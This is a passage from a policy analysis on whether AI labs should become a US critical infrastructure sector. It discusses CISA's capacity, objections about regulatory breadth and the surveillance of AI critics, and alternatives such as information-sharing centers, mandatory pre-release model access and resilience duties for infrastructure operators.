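Kelly and Maksimov do not name a lead agency in their list of measures for the memorandum, but Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense as the lead because of its legal mission, experience with other sectors and work on cross-industry problems. Kolasky, who expects labs to be designated eventually, also considers CISA well placed. But he warned that the existing 16 sectors "are all over the place in terms of how they're functioning", so telling AI companies to copy them would not guarantee much.

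Hayden expects government agencies to compete for the lead role on AI. He recalled that during the effort to create a space sector, everyone in government had to agree on which agency came first. The Commerce and Treasury departments have already become prominent in AI policy.

Events since then suggest he was right. On October 4, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the task force would reach out to critical infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). A sector risk management agency would normally do much of that work. A month later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts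 its AI task force*, found that CISA had been absent from public discussions of the group. Experts told him the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Other officials have talked about AI mainly as something that infrastructure companies use. Starks's *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in late September Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, described plans to build AI into critical infrastructure to improve its cybersecurity and urged chief executives to monitor their AI agents. This is compatible with designating labs but is not an argument for it.

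### Whether CISA could do the job

The most practical objection to giving CISA another sector is its loss of staff. Axios reported in May 2026 that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. An industry source said that companies found it harder to know whom to give threat intelligence to, a basic failing in an agency meant to coordinate them. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than a thousand departures, including important experts on AI security. Andersen said CISA was nevertheless ready to take a leading role in carrying out the executive order on AI security.

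The White House's proposed budget for 2027 would remove as many as 766 more posts. Montgomery testified that it would also halve risk management funding and cut stakeholder engagement by 65 percent, and a sector agency depends heavily on both. Congress may refuse; appropriators resisted a smaller cut the year before. But in 2023, before Trump returned to office, congressional auditors had already found that sector risk management agencies lacked the funds to carry out their mission.

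CISA has begun to rebuild, giving priority to operational teams and regional staff as it brings in the roughly 250 recruits it had lined up by September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even if all of them arrive, they will replace less than a quarter of the people who left, and most may not be AI specialists.

The agency also lacks a permanent director. In November, after the post had been vacant for nearly 22 months, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief (DiMolfetta, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*, 2026). Palantir would probably belong to the AI sector as Kelly and Maksimov define it. At his confirmation hearing, LoSapio avoided questions about CISA's budget, staffing and priorities (Geller, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*,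 2026).

The confirmation of Trump's CISA nominee is uncertain. *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, plan to place holds on the nomination. That would make it harder to confirm him before Democrats take control of the Senate in January. *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) explains that Andersen, the acting director, is approaching the legal time limit on his service. If the president created an AI sector and Congress provided no extra money, whoever runs CISA would have to staff it with people who already look after nine other sectors.

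## The case against designation, and the alternatives

CISA's lack of staff is a reason to postpone designating an AI sector, but Congress could fix that with more funding. Two other objections would apply even if CISA were fully staffed. Critics of regulation think the category of critical infrastructure is already too broad to carry legal duties. Critics of the AI industry fear that designation would help companies and police monitor people who oppose AI.

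### Breadth and burden

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, made the first argument in early 2024 in *Critical Risks*. *Critical Risks* was about regulating AI used inside existing sectors, such as software that helps balance a power grid, and did not discuss making AI a sector of its own. But it objects to the critical infrastructure category itself, so its argument would also apply to AI as a 17th sector.

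Mercatus argues that the government created its list of critical infrastructure sectors to share information. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials wanted to connect scattered warnings, so including as many industries as possible made sense. A perfume maker loses little by receiving a threat bulletin it doesn't need, but it could lose much more if Congress attached security rules to the same list.

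The 16 critical infrastructure sectors are broad. CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes cosmetics, perfumes, bookbinding and vehicle paint. Transportation includes vanpools and ride-hailing. Commercial facilities include 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centers, along with hotels, film and casinos. According to CISA documents that Mercatus cites, the chemical sector accounts for 25 percent of US GDP, commercial facilities for 20 percent and healthcare for 17.4 percent. Those figures may count some activity twice, but they make it plausible that the 16 sectors cover most of the economy.

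Because of this breadth, even a carefully limited law can apply widely. In 2023 Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI bill that both parties regarded as restrained. Some of its rules would have applied only to AI that significantly affects the "direct management and operation" of critical infrastructure. Mercatus pointed out that this could include the software that manages cooling in a data center, or a driverless Lyft car, because ride-hailing belongs to the transportation sector.

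Companies also suffer from not knowing whether a rule will apply to them. Mercatus complained in 2024 that CISA had not finished the CIRCIA reporting rule two years after Congress passed the law, and the rule is still pending.

The direct cost of reporting looks modest by comparison. CISA estimated in its 2024 proposal that CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organizations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion. That averages roughly $400 a year per organization, although a company that suffers a serious attack would pay far more. Mercatus itself expected the reporting rules to have little impact and worried more about what Congress might add later.

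Duplication could be a bigger burden for data center operators, some of which would answer to two regulators under the British bill.

The best reply is that designation alone imposes very little, as the British experience shows. If legislators add duties, they can limit them to the largest or most important companies, as the power thresholds in the British bill are meant to do. Breadth is also less of a problem for frontier labs than for the whole AI sector that ARI proposes, because there are only a few such labs.

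This answers most of the objection, but Congress sometimes imposes duties on listed sectors later, as it did with CIRCIA. A lab that welcomed designation for the free threat intelligence could not be sure what duties would follow.

### Surveillance of AI's critics

Daniel Boguslaw, a reporter for the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, has made the civil liberties argument in several articles. In November 2026 he wrote that designation would expand the exchange of information about US citizens between AI companies and federal law enforcement. Unnamed sources told him it would serve largely to increase surveillance of individual critics. He has better evidence for what companies and police already do than for this prediction.

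#### What companies and police already do

In September Boguslaw described Anthropic's security operation, using job postings and a podcast interview with two of its security managers. One manager recalled that Samdesk, a risk-detection contractor, had given Anthropic an hour's warning that protesters had moved a demonstration earlier. The company sent a visiting executive through a hotel service entrance to avoid it. A job posting for an intelligence specialist listed activism among the threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime.

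Anthropic has also told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks concerning behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process". It reported a man to San Francisco police for telling its chatbot that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man later told a newspaper he had not been serious. Anthropic did not respond to the *Prospect*'s request for comment.

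Much of this is ordinary corporate security. Few people would want a company to ignore a message about shooting its chief executive, and taking a different route to avoid a protest does not stop anyone from protesting. The job posting is more worrying because it lists lawful activism alongside terrorism.

Other companies sell this kind of monitoring. Boguslaw (2026) reported in August that RANE Network, a corporate intelligence company, had offered the federal energy regulator a tailored report on hostility to the technology industry. Liferaft, an online surveillance company, had analyzed thousands of posts that included "opposition to new data centers".

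Android Authority, summarizing an article Boguslaw wrote for *Wired*, describes internal memos about "anti-tech violent extremism" from the FBI, DHS and fusion centers, offices where federal, state and local agencies pool information. One regional center treated photographing a data center as potentially suspicious. *Cops Are Spying on People Who Criticize AI Data Centers Online* quotes a Philadelphia police spokesperson as saying the area's fusion center respects lawful opinion and peaceful advocacy.

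All of this happened without an AI sector. The concern about surveillance is therefore reasonable, but rejecting designation would not end the monitoring.

#### What designation might add

Boguslaw predicts that labs would receive more intelligence from federal agencies and gain influence over what those agencies treat as a threat. The first prediction will probably come true if the president adopts ARI's proposal, which would have intelligence agencies share threat assessments with the industry. The second is plausible, but he gives no example of designation having this effect in another sector.

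Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) bases its case on threats such as data poisoning and distillation, which do not involve protesters. But ARI also wants audits of physical and personnel security at data centers, and officials could easily extend that work to protests unless someone told them not to.

The president could reduce the risk by limiting the sharing to technical evidence of attacks and excluding information about lawful protest. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a partial model, since it requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to a cyber threat before they share data under the act.

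Broader privacy laws would help whether or not AI were designated a critical infrastructure sector. Testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Matthew Guariglia warned a House subcommittee that AI can combine scattered data into an intimate portrait of someone's politics, religion and health, and that trade secrets and government secrecy together can hide mistakes (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). He urged Congress to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed a bill to do this in 2024, by 219 to 199, but it did not become law.

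#### Trespass at data centers

Some states punish trespass more severely at critical infrastructure. In Florida, it carries up to five years in prison, compared with at most 60 days for ordinary trespass on private property, according to the *US Protest Law Tracker* from ICNL, a nonprofit law center. The Florida act (Laws of Florida, 2024) also lets owners claim triple damages from people who damage a facility. Alabama and Arkansas have severe penalties too.

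A federal designation would not automatically extend these penalties to data centers, because states write their own definitions of critical infrastructure, many of which focus on pipelines and utilities. Florida's definition includes telecommunications facilities, which may or may not cover a data center. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1033* (2026) added military installations and oil platforms to the state's trespass law, but not data centers by name.

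Some state legislators have tried to include data centers in critical infrastructure laws. AP's *Critical Infrastructure Bill Passes Wyoming Legislature* describes a bill that would have raised penalties for trespassing at data centers and other sites. Governor Matt Mead vetoed it in 2018. In 2026 the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model state laws, posted a draft *Critical Infrastructure Security Act* that also covers data centers. It would make unauthorized entry a misdemeanor, or a felony if the trespasser seriously interrupts an essential service. Its findings oppose criminalizing peaceful advocacy merely because it happens near critical infrastructure.

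The draft also covers any facility "so vital to this State or the United States" that losing it would be debilitating. Under wording like that, a prosecutor could cite a federal designation as evidence that a lab's offices qualify. This indirect effect is probably the main way federal designation could increase the penalties protesters face.

### Ways to get the benefits without a new sector

People who want a critical infrastructure sector for AI hope it would lead to outside checks on labs' models or security, more sharing of information about threats, and essential services that keep running when an AI system fails. Other measures could provide some of this without a new sector.

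| Measure | Oversight of labs | Threat sharing | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing key companies | None | Some | Some |
| Letting chosen sites stop drones | None | None | Against drones only |
| An information-sharing center for AI | None | Yes | Indirect |
| Mandatory access to new models | Yes, before release | Some, through government guidance | Indirect |
| Voluntary testing and audits | Yes, for companies that take part | Some | Indirect |
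| Duties on infrastructure operators that use AI | None | None | Yes |

#### Listing single companies or sites

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed a short list of "systemically important critical infrastructure". RAND later turned the commission's criteria into formulas for deciding what qualifies. Mercatus supports the idea but wants Congress to put the limits into law, because an agency could keep expanding a list it controls.

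The government has already adopted a looser version through NSM-22's non-public list and CISA's talks with about 100 companies. This suits frontier labs well because CISA could give OpenAI priority without deciding whether every company with a chatbot is critical. But the list imposes no security standards, and because it is secret, the public can't easily judge whether the government chose well. A test based on how widely a company's failure would be felt might also exclude a lab with a dangerous model but few customers.

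Senator Tom Cotton's Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act has a narrower purpose: it would let the private owners of individually selected sites use jamming, nets, projectiles and other means against drones. Cotton said AI data centers could qualify if DHS, after consulting the Department of Energy, designated them as high-risk sites, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*.

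The Iranian strikes in the Gulf show why owners might want this power. But the bill would do nothing about hackers or stolen model weights, and equipment that stops a hobbyist's drone may not stop a military one. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that the bill would give companies a power that belongs to the state, with little public accountability. Cotton replies that owners could act only against a "credible threat". A guard might still mistake a journalist's drone for an attack, so the training and supervision that DHS required would be very important.

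#### An information-sharing center for AI

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI would be the most direct way for labs to compare the attacks they face, and it would not require designating a sector. But the one the White House ordered in 2025 has been slow to arrive. An ISAC also cannot make a lab fix its security, and labs may hesitate to reveal weaknesses to competitors.

Other groups have started to fill the gap. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI initiative against cyber risks to infrastructure, that same week. The two appear to be the same effort. An industry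 alliance that includes Nvidia plans its own exchange for AI security findings, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for another group, a government center that would combine intelligence on AI threats. Hayden told CyberScoop that CISA could also gather labs at short notice through ANCHOR-CI. With so many groups, a lab might have to report the same attack several times, or might assume that someone else had already passed on the warning.

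All these arrangements would work better if companies had legal protection when they share threat information. The 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits and from antitrust claims, which are a concern for competing labs. But it was close to expiring in November, when the White House task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Renewing the law could do more for threat sharing than creating a critical infrastructure sector for AI.

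#### Voluntary and mandatory checks on labs

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites labs to submit advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Senator Mark Warner's S.5061 would require labs to give the NSA access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A board based at NIST would develop the tests for deciding which models are capable enough to be covered.

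A lab that planned to release a model on March 22 would have until March 1 to provide the weights and the software needed to run them. If the NSA discovered on March 20 that the model could break into water utilities, the agency could advise the lab, but the lab could ignore the advice and release the model on schedule. The bill requires labs to provide access but not to get approval before release, and it does not say what happens if the testing is unfinished.

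A lab that refused access could be fined at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. At that minimum, a full year would cost $36.5 million, which a large lab could afford. The government would still learn much more about new models under the bill than under a voluntary system that labs can leave.

It would also create new risks. Every extra copy of the weights is another copy to protect. The NSA both defends and attacks computer systems, and Guariglia criticized it for keeping software flaws secret for its own use, which hostile hackers then found and exploited. A lab might reasonably want the agency to promise to disclose any flaws it found with the lab's model. King & Spalding thinks Warner's proposals are unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

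Warner's separate data center bill, S.5054, is mainly about public accountability. It would make sites with a power demand of at least 25 MW disclose their water and electricity use and details of their backup power. These disclosures would help communities judge a project, but the bill would not require better security. Publishing how much backup fuel a site holds might help an attacker.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the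 companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they must choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

Good auditors could examine how a lab protects its weights, which pre-release testing does not cover. But the commitments are voluntary, and CISA has had no visible role in the task force that sets the deadlines.

AI companies have also proposed an industry body to oversee safety standards, modeled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Its rules could be stricter than voluntary commitments if the government required labs to join and let the body punish them.

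#### Duties on operators that depend on AI

A government could also regulate the power companies, hospitals and banks that use AI. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), argues that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle to stop. The effects of an AI failure could range from a false fraud alert at a bank to a water outage if the failure is in a utility's control system.

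They also expect AI to replace some of the people who could step in when it fails, so making the systems resilient would be cheaper now than after those staff have gone. A regulator could, for example, require a hospital to show that it can work for a day without its main AI model, or switch to another one. If it can, an outage at a lab is much less likely to become an emergency, which would weaken the argument that the lab itself is critical infrastructure.

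A backup model would not help if it had the same flaw as the first, so some operators would need a way to work without AI. These duties also would not stop anyone from stealing model weights, but operators could limit what a thief could do with a stolen model by making their own software harder to attack. Guariglia recommended installing security updates faster and using programming languages that prevent common memory errors, which he said account for at least 65 percent of software vulnerabilities.

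The Mercatus objection applies most strongly here because it was written about this kind of regulation. A duty on every AI user in the 16 sectors would cover casinos and perfume makers. Regulators could avoid this by applying the duty only where an AI failure would interrupt an essential service, such as water, electricity or emergency care.
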